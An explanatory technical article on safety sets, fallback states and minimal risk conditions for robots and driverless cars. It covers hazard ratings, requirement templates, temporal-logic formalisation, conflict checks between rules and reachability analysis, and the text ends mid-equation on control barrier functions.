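# Safety Sets and Fallback States for Robots and Autonomous Vehicles

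## What counts as a safe condition for a machine

A safety specification is a document that lists the conditions under which a machine's builders will call it safe. A robot arm's specification might limit its speed and force near people, while a driverless car's might cover speed, distance to other traffic, and the state of the brakes and sensors. Engineers design to the specification, and regulators or outside assessors check the machine against it. The states and conditions it declares safe make up the machine's *safety set* (control theorists usually write "safe set"). If the builders overlook a hazard, meaning a condition of the machine or its surroundings that can lead to harm, the machine can stay inside its safety set and still injure someone.

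Part of the specification covers normal operation. A car on a motorway, for example, must stay in its lane, keep enough distance from the vehicle ahead to brake in time, and drive only when the weather lets its sensors work reliably. The rest lists the fallback states the machine must reach when it can no longer do its job because a part has broken or the surroundings have changed. One such state is being stopped on the hard shoulder, the paved emergency strip beside a motorway's traffic lanes.

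### Machines that are safe when they stop

For many older machines, stopping was the obvious fallback state. On a metal-stamping press with an interlocked guard, opening the guard cuts the drive and the ram halts. On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe along the carriages holds the brakes off, so if a hose bursts, the air escapes and the brakes come on without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

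Engineers commonly call a system fail-safe if it moves into a defined "safe state" when it fails, according to *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), a survey of how car engineers use such terms. Some of the surveyed definitions also require the system to stay there until someone intervenes, for instance with an external reset. The survey quotes one definition of the safe state as a condition in which the vehicle and its occupants are safe. This is nearly circular and leaves out everybody outside the vehicle. A more useful working definition is a state, specified in advance, that the machine can hold and in which any remaining hazards are low enough to tolerate.

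Stopping counted as a safe state because a stationary machine was harmless. A stopped press cannot crush a hand. A stopped train can still be hit by another train, but railways handled that risk outside the train, with signals that keep following trains out of the occupied stretch of track, so the brake itself could be crude.

Switching off the software is still enough to make some modern machines safe. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The catalogue suggests that the safe response for a moving driverless vehicle might have to include slowing down gradually and sending warning signals.

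If the computer driving a car at 110 km/h loses power and no backup takes over, the car rolls on at about 30 metres per second with nothing steering it. Even with working brakes, the car needs about ten seconds and more than 150 metres to stop at a fairly gentle deceleration of 3 m/s², and something has to steer and watch the road throughout. Once stopped, the car is an obstacle in a lane where other drivers arrive at full speed, and a motorway has no signal that automatically holds them back.

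A car often has to keep working for a while after a failure. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) calls a system *fail-operational* if it stays operable despite a failure, and says this is needed when switching off does not immediately give a safe state. Staying operable requires redundant equipment and is possible only for a limited time. The paper describes a "fault-tolerant time interval", after which the failure becomes critical. The system must reach its safe state before the interval ends. A system may also continue with reduced ability under tighter limits, such as a lower speed. Engineers call this fail-degraded behaviour or degraded operation.

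### The vocabulary of automated driving

Most of the terms for road vehicles come from two documents. One is J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, call it today's prevalent taxonomy, though they also report many complaints that it is unclear. The other is *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), the fifth version of a vocabulary from BSI, the British national standards body. It adapts much of SAE's wording. BSI now sells a sixth version, *Connected and Automated Mobility (CAM). Vocabulary* (2025), in its place.

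Both start from the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. It does not include choosing the destination. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS because it only intervenes for a moment.

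The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. These can include road type, location, weather, time of day and traffic. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that may drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

*Fallback* is what the system or a person does when normal operation cannot continue because something relevant to driving has failed or the vehicle is leaving its ODD. Under SAE's definition, a person performing the fallback may take the wheel and keep driving, but an ADS must bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition* (MRC), the stable, stopped state that ends a trip which cannot or should not continue. The term in the UN's 2026 rules is "mitigated risk condition". According to the summary of a UN working paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is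 expected to end up fully stopped with the parking brake on.

The *minimal risk manoeuvre* (MRM) is the driving that takes the vehicle from normal operation to the minimal risk condition (MRC). Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation agency, describes the manoeuvre as the process of coming to a stop and the condition as the stopped state. The distinction matters because either can be unsafe even when the other is safe. A car can make a dangerous lane change to reach a safe parking place, or brake smoothly but stop just beyond a blind bend.

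BSI notes that the manoeuvre must lie within the vehicle's ODD, whereas SAE allows an ADS to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it performs the fallback. SAE's version looks more workable, since leaving the ODD is one of the standard reasons for a fallback. For example, if thick fog closes in on a car designed for clear weather, the car has to perform the manoeuvre in fog, outside its ODD.

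Not every automatic stop counts as a minimal risk condition (MRC). In what SAE calls a "failure mitigation strategy", the vehicle brings itself to a controlled stop in its path because the automated driving system (ADS) has stopped working or a person has ignored a request to take over. A fallback may also leave the vehicle stationary with its hazard lights on, but SAE uses the term MRC only for the outcome of a fallback.

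### Who performs the fallback

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). For fallback, the important boundary is between Levels 3 and 4.

Up to Level 2, a human drives throughout, with assistance, and handles any failure. At Level 3, the ADS performs the whole driving task, but a "fallback-ready user" must be able to take over on request. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 system loses a radar sensor and can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. It requests a takeover and keeps driving for several seconds at decreasing speed while the user gets ready. At Level 4, the ADS must perform the fallback itself, anywhere in its ODD, without relying on anyone's help. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) describes Waymo's driverless cars as the current example of this level. At Level 5, the ADS still performs the fallback itself, but its ODD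 is unlimited.

A Level 3 system may be able to pull over by itself when a clear shoulder is available. SAE explicitly says that this does not make it Level 4, because the system still relies on a person in the remaining cases. The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not on test results.

### Two stops, and a harder case between them

BSI gives two examples of an MRC. An automated vehicle with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. If a low-speed shuttle in a town has a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), it might halt at once, wherever it is.

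BSI does not give reasons for either answer, but they can be inferred. Stopping is the larger danger for the highway vehicle, because it can still sense its surroundings well enough to change lanes, and a stop among fast traffic would expose it to a severe collision from behind. For the shuttle, moving on is more dangerous because it may be unable to detect what it is about to hit. It also needs very little distance to stop, and the traffic around it has a better chance of avoiding it.

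However, the two cases differ in both the road and the severity of the fault, and in each case both considerations support the same response. The pair therefore gives no guidance for a fast vehicle with a serious fault in the sensors it most needs.

The example used from here on is a driverless car that loses part of its forward sensing while travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway with a hard shoulder. Its engine, brakes, steering and the computer that runs the ADS still work. It carries passengers but no driver, so nobody can help in the next few seconds. The car can still detect some of what lies ahead, but less reliably or less far than its designers assumed when they allowed it to drive at this speed. Braking to a stop at 3 m/s² would take 150 metres, and the ADS can no longer confirm that this distance is clear. To reach the shoulder, the car has to keep moving and steer across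 using the partly failed sensors. Stopping in its lane would reduce the time it spends driving with impaired sensing, but would leave it in the path of the traffic behind.

### Minimal risk and acceptable risk

Whatever the car does, the resulting state may be called a "minimal risk condition". The risk is minimal only relative to the other options, and may still be large. BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025), a guide to choosing among stops, has designers choose the option with the lowest total risk, counting both the manoeuvre and the place where the vehicle ends up. The choice also depends on what triggered the stop.

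Let A be the set of manoeuvre-and-stop combinations available to the vehicle, and R(a) the risk of combination a. The minimal choice, a*, is the combination in A with the lowest risk. That risk is acceptable only if R(a*) ≤ R_max, where R_max is a limit that somebody has to set separately. Even the lowest risk available can exceed R_max. For example, if three possible stops carry a 1 in 50, 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 chance of a serious collision (invented figures), 1 in 200 is the minimum but may still be far too high.

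BSI has weakened its own wording on this point. According to the version history in BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), the first definition, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". By June 2020, the purpose of the stop was only to "reduce" the risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) goes further and points out that neither stopping nor performing an MRM necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level. The paper also does not count a manoeuvre as an MRM if the vehicle performs it without analysing its surroundings, although such a manoeuvre, like any other, might end in an MRC.

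In January 2022, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described a further problem on a Stanford website. The set A depends partly on how well the manufacturer built the ADS. A car with no backup sensors has fewer options after a failure, so its "minimal" risk is higher, yet it meets the definition as well as a better car does. Taken literally, the definition also makes Level 4 meaningless. If the MRC is whatever state a given system can reach, a system that can only stop in its lane always reaches its MRC and therefore counts as Level 4.

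To remedy this, Smith splits the term in two. The *attainable* MRC is the best state the vehicle can reach given every constraint, including the faults and limits of its ADS. The *expected* MRC is the state it ought to reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for weaknesses in the ADS. The two coincide when a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, because no driver of any kind could get that car to the shoulder. They differ when a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors. The vehicle may then have to stop in its lane because it cannot detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. The expected MRC is still the shoulder, so Smith counts stopping in the lane as a failure of the ADS, though not necessarily a blameworthy one.

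He concedes that the proposal requires somebody to draw a line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle, and that it is not obvious which side a brake actuator falls on. The line is clear enough for the car at 30 m/s. Its mechanical parts work and the road has a shoulder, so it ought to end up on the shoulder. If its remaining sensors cannot find a safe way across, stopping in the lane may be the right decision at that moment, but the system will still have fallen short of what Level 4 requires.

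## Writing safety requirements as circumstances and responses

A car that loses part of its forward sensing can only do what its engineers prepared it for, so they have to decide beforehand how much loss is too much, what the car does then, and how quickly. They write these decisions as requirements of the form "when X happens, the system shall do Y within time T". To arrive at the requirements, engineers usually describe where and how the machine will work, list and rate the hazards, set a safety goal for each serious one, and derive requirements from those goals.

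### Describing the operating context

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the operating context into the tasks the machine performs without a human, the surroundings it works in, and the scenarios that can occur there. For a road vehicle, the description of the surroundings is called the operational design domain (ODD). A scenario is a sequence of events, such as a car and a pedestrian approaching the same crossing.

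The hard part is choosing how much detail to include when describing the operating environment. If the description for an office robot mentions only "walls" and "doors", nobody may notice that lidar can miss the translucent ones. But a description with every property of every object would be too large to analyse. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, suggest starting with a coarse description and adding detail only when a design decision or a safety analysis shows that it matters. They tried this on a parcel-carrying office robot, starting with little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift. Their safety analysis then identified objects that the sensors might have trouble detecting, so they tested the sensors on a cardboard box, a five-castor chair and a transparent container. No single sensor detected all three in every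 kind of lighting.

To find hazards, Hawkins and colleagues combine a scenario, a state of the surroundings and a decision by the machine. In one of their examples, a robot is following its planned path (the scenario), an object is in the way (the state), and the robot keeps its speed and direction (the decision). At each decision point, analysts compare what is really there with what the machine believes is there. The comparison also reveals hazards in cautious behaviour. For example, a car that wrongly believes a cyclist is on a roundabout may stop without warning and get hit from behind.

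### Rating the hazards of a roadworks vehicle

Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) includes the full analysis for a vehicle that protects roadworks on German hard shoulders. A human drives the vehicle to and from the site. During the work, with nobody on board, it follows a working vehicle, such as one cleaning the shoulder, at a distance of about 90 metres and a speed of no more than 12 km/h. It closes up to about 10 metres where slip roads join or leave the motorway. Its fallback state is a standstill called Safe Halt.

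The team used ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. Analysts work out how each function could go wrong, combine each malfunction with a driving situation, and rate the result on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3. Exposure, meaning how often the situation arises, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (they mostly cannot). The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (the most demanding). If all three ratings are at least 1, the analyst can add them to find the level. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

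| What goes wrong | S | E | C | Level | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering turns further or faster than specified, and the vehicle swerves across the motorway | 3 | 4 | 3 | D | Prevent steering beyond the specification |
| The vehicle drifts slowly off the shoulder and a car hits it | 3 | 4 | 1 | B | Prevent crossing of the shoulder markings |
| Safe Halt engages by mistake while a human drives at up to 90 km/h in a convoy | 2 | 4 | 2 | B | Prevent unintended mode changes |
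| The display shows the wrong mode, and the vehicle sets off into a slip-road lane | 2 | 4 | 1 | A | Show the actual mode |
| The vehicle fails to react to a person in front of a broken-down car | 2 | 2 | 1 | QM | Detect obstacles and stop |

The hazards include the fallback itself. An unplanned stop on the shoulder during roadworks does not count as a hazard, because the vehicle is slow and its warning device is on. The same function is hazardous if it engages on the drive to the site, because the vehicle then brakes at 4 m/s² in front of following traffic.

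At first, a single steering goal, staying inside the shoulder markings, covered every steering error, so the sensors, control logic and actuators all inherited a high rating. The team then wrote a separate goal that caps the steering angle. With the cap, any remaining drift is slow enough for other drivers to react, so the original goal drops to B. The most demanding work now goes into a limiter, which is far simpler to build to level D than a perception system.

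The team also dropped its plan for the vehicle to drive around obstacles by using the right-hand traffic lane, because this proved too difficult for the project's resources.

Severity and controllability are rated entirely by expert judgement, so the ratings are less exact than they look. In both the wrong-display and drifting scenarios, a car hits the vehicle at a high speed difference, yet the first is rated S2 and the second S3, with no reason given. An S3 rating would move the display goal from A to B. Stolte and colleagues themselves warn that experts alone could miss scenarios, which could lead to an unsafe system.

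Another of their goals says that leaving the tolerance range must trigger Safe Halt. This has a circumstance and a response but no time limit. Most of the figures needed to work one out are in the analysis, which assumes a sideways drift of about 0.4 m/s. If the lane marking is 0.6 metres (an invented figure) beyond the edge of the tolerance range, the vehicle crosses it after 1.5 seconds. Braking from 12 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 0.8 seconds, which leaves 0.7 seconds to detect the drift and apply the brakes. With a small margin, the requirement becomes: "When the vehicle leaves its tolerance range, it shall begin braking to Safe Halt within 0.6 seconds."

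### Sentence patterns

In *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)* (2009), Alistair Mavin and three colleagues proposed a standard way to write such sentences. They were extracting requirements for aircraft engine controllers and wanted to avoid common faults such as vagueness and ambiguity. EARS has five templates, shown here with examples for the driverless car.

| Pattern | Used for | Example |
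|---|---|---|
| (no keyword) | What always holds | The ADS shall keep the vehicle within the speed limit. |
| When | An event | When a passenger requests a stop, the ADS shall acknowledge the request within 2 seconds. |
| While | A continuing state | While the vehicle is stopped on the hard shoulder, the ADS shall keep the hazard lights on. |
| Where | Optional equipment | Where the vehicle has a rear radar, the ADS shall check it before each lane change. |
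| If–then | A fault or other unwanted event | If the distance confirmed clear falls below the stopping distance, then the ADS shall brake at 3 m/s² or more within 0.5 seconds. |

Writers can combine the keywords, as in "While the vehicle is moving, when ...". Hawkins and colleagues recommend the templates and add that a system-level requirement should describe what the whole machine visibly does, leaving the brakes and other components to later, more detailed requirements. They also point out that a template removes only grammatical ambiguity, so the words still need definitions. For this reason, Lúcio, Rahman and colleagues (2017), in *Just Formal Enough?*, built an editor that ties EARS sentences to a glossary of controller terms.

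EARS does not require writers to state a deadline. "If the forward radar fails, then the ADS shall stop the vehicle" fits the template, but a car that stops an hour after the failure still meets the requirement.

### From a sentence to a formula

A computer can check requirements only if they have an exact meaning. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) provides this by using a restricted form of English called FRETish. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2025) explains that a FRETish sentence has fields for scope (such as an operating mode), condition, component, timing and response. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are required.

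Take the if–then sentence from the table. Let *range_short* mean that the distance the sensors can confirm as clear is less than the distance the car needs to stop. Let *braking* mean that the car is slowing at 3 m/s² or more. If the controller runs ten times a second, half a second is five steps, or "ticks". The FRETish version is:

`whenever range_short ADS shall within 5 ticks satisfy braking`

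The scope is missing, so the requirement applies at all times. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or at some later moment". With the time limit attached to F, the requirement reads:

G (range_short → F≤5 braking)

Whenever the confirmed distance is too short, the car must be braking within the next five ticks. The time limit can also be written using X, which means "at the next tick", as "braking now, or X braking, or XX braking", and so on up to five Xs.

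Once it is this exact, the requirement turns out to be wrong. A car that only touched its brakes briefly every half second would satisfy it. The car should keep braking until the confirmed distance is long enough again, which needs the operator U ("until"):

G (range_short → F≤5 (braking U ¬range_short))

The symbol ¬ means "not". As the car slows, it needs less distance to stop, so the condition eventually clears. If the sensors can still confirm 80 metres, it clears at about 22 m/s (79 km/h). The car is then in degraded operation and can look for a place to stop. The formula also doesn't cover sensor dropouts shorter than half a second, which the engineers may or may not want.

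If the writer leaves out the timing field, FRET assumes "eventually", which sets no deadline, so the default deserves some suspicion. Farrell and colleagues wrote 211 requirements across four FRET projects and never used the "within" option, although some of the versions they worked with may not have offered it. Using FRET did show them how much plain language leaves out. For example, 14 requirements from an aircraft engine manufacturer's supplier grew to 42 after discussions with experts and a look at the test cases. Because sensors are never certain to work, some requirements need a probability as well as a deadline. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends FRET to probabilistic requirements.

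### Rules with exceptions

Many rules stop applying when something more important comes up. Researchers on care robots often face this problem, and some of them write "SLEEC" rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural harms the rules are meant to prevent. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for these rules built from the words "when", "then", "unless" and "within". In a standard example, the robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a version in which the robot opens the curtains even then if the user is highly distressed.

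The word "unless" can be ambiguous. Logicians often read "p unless q" as "p or q", which leaves open what happens when q is true, and the meaning of a chain of exceptions can depend on how the reader groups them. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* therefore replaces "unless" with if–then–else. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) keeps the word but always reads "A unless B unless C" as "(A unless B) unless C", so the last exception takes precedence. For example, when the user asks for open curtains, the robot first checks for distress and, if it finds any, opens them. Otherwise, it leaves them closed if the user is undressed and opens them if not.

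### How a set of rules fails

A set of rules can fail even when each rule looks sensible. The following first draft for the driverless car is flawed in this way, and its figures are invented.

| Rule | Circumstance | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The distance confirmed clear is below the stopping distance | Brake at 3 m/s² or more | 0.5 s |
| 2 | The vehicle behind is less than one second away | Brake at no more than 1 m/s² | Immediately |
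| 3 | A fallback has begun and the ADS detects a clear shoulder | Stop on the shoulder | 60 s |
| 4 | A fallback has begun and the ADS detects an obstacle on the shoulder | Stop in the lane | 20 s |
| 5 | There is ice on the road ahead | Slow to 50 km/h | 10 s |
| 6 | The vehicle has stopped | Switch on the hazard lights | (none) |

A check for conflicts tests whether the circumstances of each pair of rules can occur together and, if so, whether any action satisfies both responses. Rules 1 and 2 fail this check because a car can lose forward sensing while someone is tailgating it, and no deceleration is both at least 3 and at most 1 m/s². The car can still obey both rules if the tailgater drops back within half a second, so the conflict depends on what the tailgater does.

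Kolyakov and colleagues call this a situational conflict. In their example, a care robot must call the emergency services within 300 seconds of a smoke alarm, but another rule blocks the call if a person lying on the floor has not agreed to it. The rules conflict only when the alarm goes off while someone is on the floor and has not agreed to the call. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar conflict between alerting a caregiver and respecting the user's privacy.

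Six rules make only 15 pairs, which a person can check by hand. Larger sets need software, partly because three rules can be impossible to satisfy together even when every pair is compatible. The tool by Kolyakov and colleagues translates the rules into logic and searches for a situation that leads to a conflict. In an early trial, eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, wrote 233 rules, and the checks found 40 problems. According to the Space ROS documentation, FRET has a related "realizability" check, which tests whether any system could meet all the requirements at once. These tools can't determine which rule should take priority. For the car, someone has to judge whether hitting an unseen object is worse than being hit from behind, and write the exception into rule 1 or rule 2.

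To check for gaps, list every combination of the conditions that the rules depend on and see which rule covers it. For rules 3 and 4, there are four combinations once a fallback has begun:

| ADS detects a clear shoulder | ADS detects an obstacle there | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | 4 |
| No | No | None |
| Yes | Yes | 3 and 4, in conflict |

The third row is the gap, and a car with damaged sensors is quite likely to end up in it. The fourth can occur when two sensors disagree. An if–then–else rule fixes both problems: if the ADS detects a clear shoulder and no obstacle there, it stops on the shoulder, and otherwise it stops in the lane. The car then has an instruction in every row, though whether the lane is the right place to stop in the "otherwise" case is a separate question.

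To find gaps in the rules with the SLEEC tools, the user names an unwanted outcome, such as a car still driving ten minutes after its fallback began. The software then searches for a situation in which the machine obeys every rule and the outcome still happens. This method can only find gaps that lead to an outcome the user has named. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts between rules first, because they can distort the search.

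The car may be unable to sense the trigger for Rule 5, since ice can look like wet tarmac. Osborne and Hawkins advise choosing a variable that matters for safety and that existing equipment can measure, such as loss of grip or an obscured lens rather than rain. However, a car that measures grip through its own wheels detects ice only after driving onto it. Triggers also need hysteresis, meaning different thresholds for switching on and off. Osborne and Hawkins describe a robot that enters restricted operation at 11 lux. Without a higher threshold for leaving restricted operation, fast-moving clouds could make the robot speed up and slow down repeatedly.

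Rule 6 lacks only a deadline. Adding one on paper is easy, but someone could easily omit it when translating the rule into a form that a computer can verify.

### A verified rule on a nuclear inspection robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, added a separate safety program to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and the safety program can override it. They implemented a single requirement: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. FRET turned this into

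G (too_close → F stopped)

and "immediately" became "eventually". The authors had to accept this because AJPF, the model checker they used, does not support the "next" operator X and so could not express an explicit deadline. A robot that stopped a week later would satisfy the formula.

AJPF checked every possible run of the safety program and confirmed that whenever the program believes the robot is too close to something, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. A second proof, written in the verification language Dafny, models the component that passes speed commands to the wheels. It shows that the component sends a zero speed after a stop request and otherwise forwards commands unchanged.

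The first proof is about the program's beliefs, and the belief "stopped" is weak evidence that the robot is stationary. The program adds this belief right after issuing the stop command, without measuring the wheels, so the property would hold even if the motors failed to respond. The proof also leaves out sensor errors and message delays. At 1 m/s, a robot travels 5 cm in a twentieth of a second, so even a small delay can cause a collision. The Dafny proof covers a model of the component, not the Python version that runs on the robot.

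Tests covered some of this, in a simulated nuclear store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which were moved during the run. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold. The paper acknowledges that a hardware cut-off could do the same job at present, and that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, for instance if it stops near a hazard. If a second rule told the robot to leave at once when radiation was too high, an obstacle 4 cm away in a contaminated area would trigger both rules, and the existing proofs would not establish which one to follow.

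### Open environments and the catch-all rule

One objection is that nobody can list everything that might happen on a public road. Hawkins and colleagues agree that an exhaustive list is impossible for somewhere like an urban street. Stolte and colleagues needed several rounds and found it challenging to take everything relevant into account, even for a vehicle that follows another along a hard shoulder at 12 km/h.

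The usual reply is that the list does not have to be exhaustive, because the ODD excludes many circumstances and a catch-all rule covers the rest: "If no other rule applies, or the vehicle leaves its ODD, then the ADS shall begin a minimal risk manoeuvre within T seconds." On paper, every circumstance then has a response. The roadworks team did much the same when it gave up the traffic lane and made Safe Halt the response to leaving the system's limits.

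The catch-all works only if the machine detects that conditions are unfamiliar. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and then encounters sleet. They suggest cautious margins, such as a limit of 12 km/h for a drone able to fly in winds of 15 km/h. A margin helps when conditions worsen gradually, but it does little against a flash flood and nothing when the machine misclassifies something new as familiar. If an object lies in the road and the software classifies the road as clear, an ordinary rule ("continue") applies and the catch-all is never triggered. Better sensing or an independent cross-check might help there, but more rules would not.

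The catch-all response works well when the engineers overlooked a circumstance but the machine can detect that it is unfamiliar, and poorly when the machine misclassifies the circumstance. A narrow ODD helps with both problems because it contains fewer circumstances to overlook or misclassify. The response must also be safe wherever it starts. A slow vehicle already on the hard shoulder can nearly always stop safely. For a car at 30 m/s in a traffic lane, "begin a minimal risk manoeuvre" is of little use unless the car can still complete one safely from its current position and speed.

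## Computing which states are safe

Whether a car can still complete a stop depends on its speed, its distance from whatever is ahead and how hard it can brake. Engineers therefore turn the written conditions into formulas that the car's computer can evaluate as it drives. The formulas also make vague terms in a specification precise. For example, *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) describes a car approaching a pedestrian crossing while a parked van blocks its view, and sets the goal of approaching at "adequate speed". The paper gives no number because the right speed varies with the weather, the distances and what other people do, so the car has to calculate it at the time.

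The *state* of a machine, x, is the list of numbers that describes it and its surroundings at one moment. For a car driving straight towards an obstacle, the state can be just the distance to the obstacle, d, and the speed, v. The *control input*, u, is the quantity the machine can choose. Here it is the car's acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. A model specifies how the state changes. For this car, d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u.

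Engineers describe the safety set with a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the state meets the specification and negative otherwise, so the set is {x : h(x) ≥ 0}. If the only condition is that the car must not hit the obstacle, h(x) = d works. With several conditions, h can be the minimum of a set of such functions, one per condition, so that it is negative whenever any condition fails.

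### States that meet every condition and are still doomed

Suppose the car is one metre from a wall and travelling at 30 m/s. Then h = 1 and the car is inside its safety set, because it has not hit the wall. It will hit the wall about a thirtieth of a second later. Stopping would take 45 metres even if the car braked at 10 m/s², roughly the most that ordinary tyres allow on dry tarmac.

*Inevitable collision states* introduced the term for states from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever the machine does next. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, shows that for straight-line motion the region of these states in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the speed. He also gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. A collision may already be inevitable at the entrance, long before the aeroplane is near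 a wall. If so, it is also inevitable for any aeroplane that can no longer avoid entering the cave.

The useful part of the safety set is its *invariant part*, which remains after removing the doomed states. It contains every state from which the machine can always act to stay in the safety set. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the two definitions that control theorists use. A set is *forward invariant* under a particular controller if a machine that starts in the set stays there for as long as that controller runs it. A set is *control invariant* if at least one controller makes it forward invariant.

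The invariant part is easy to find for a car and a wall, but not for most machines. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state is doomed, and *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations are either overly cautious or give no proper guarantee.

### How fast the car may drive with damaged sensors

The earlier stopping distance of 150 metres assumed gentle braking and an instant response. If the system takes a reaction time ρ to respond and then brakes at a rate b, the car needs

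stopping distance = vρ + v²/(2b)

With ρ = 0.5 s and b = 4 m/s², that is 15 + 112.5 = 127.5 metres. The car is in the invariant part only if it can confirm that at least this much road is clear. Solving for the speed gives the fastest it may go when its sensors can confirm a range R:

v_max = −bρ + √(b²ρ² + 2bR)

If a fault cuts the sensing range to 100 metres, the limit drops to about 26.3 m/s (95 km/h). Other faults lower it too, as these invented cases show:

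| Condition of the car | Range | Reaction | Braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 127.5 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 30 m/s |
| Slower computer | 127.5 m | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 28.1 m/s |
| Reduced forward sensing | 100 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 26.3 m/s |
| Half the braking force | 127.5 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 21.6 m/s |
| Reduced sensing and half the braking force | 100 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 19 m/s |

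The invariant part therefore shrinks when the equipment degrades, and a car can end up outside it without changing its speed or position. At 30 m/s, a sensing range of 100 metres is 27.5 metres shorter than the car's stopping distance. If a stationary obstacle lay just beyond that range, the car would hit it at about 15 m/s.

If the car was obeying the rule before the fault, its situation is better than this suggests. Its sensors had just confirmed 127.5 metres of clear road, so it can still stop within that distance if it brakes at once and nothing has moved in. This is one reason to keep a ready-made stopping trajectory on board. Once the car slows below 26.3 m/s, it is back inside the smaller set and can continue in degraded operation.

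### Working backwards from the collision

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts with collisions and calculates backwards in time which states lead to them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method as a game between two players. The first is the controller, which tries to avoid a collision. The second represents everything the controller can't control, such as wind or another vehicle, and always makes the choice that is worst for the controller.

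The method needs a model f(x, a, b) of how the state changes, where a is the controller's input and b is now the disturbance, along with limits on both. It also needs a function g(x) that is zero or negative in the states to avoid. A computer then solves

∂G/∂t + max_a min_b [∇G · f(x, a, b)] = 0, starting from G(0, x) = g(x)

for earlier and earlier times t. G(t, x) is the final value of g if both players play perfectly from state x. Where G is zero or negative, the disturbance can force a collision. The solution also gives the best control input for each state, so the method produces a controller as well as a set.

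This version covers only collisions at exactly the end of the period. A safety analysis has to cover collisions at any moment within it, so Bansal and colleagues use a similar equation whose solution they call a backward reachable *tube*. For the braking car, with no disturbance and no reaction time, the doomed states are those with d < v²/8. At 30 m/s, the boundary is 112.5 metres, and the half-second reaction time adds the other 15.

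The main drawback is that the amount of computation grows rapidly with the number of variables. The usual technique calculates G at every point on a grid. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, three need a million and eight need 10¹⁶. Splitting a system into smaller, linked parts can greatly reduce the computation, and Bansal and colleagues report exact results for a quadrotor model with ten variables. However, the system must have a suitable structure.

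Another option is to train a neural network to approximate the set of safe states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) did this for a delivery robot moving at constant speed, using only synthetic warehouse data for training. The network supplied a *safety filter*, a program that checks the ordinary planner's commands and changes the unsafe ones. With either of two versions of the filter, the robot completed all ten randomly arranged obstacle courses. The same planner without a filter completed at most four, and the best unfiltered planner completed seven. Adding a filter to an unchanged planner therefore produced a large gain, though ten courses is a small test and a learned boundary lacks the guarantee of an exact solution.

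### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid. The designer proposes a function h and checks that the machine can always satisfy one inequality. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, write it as

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

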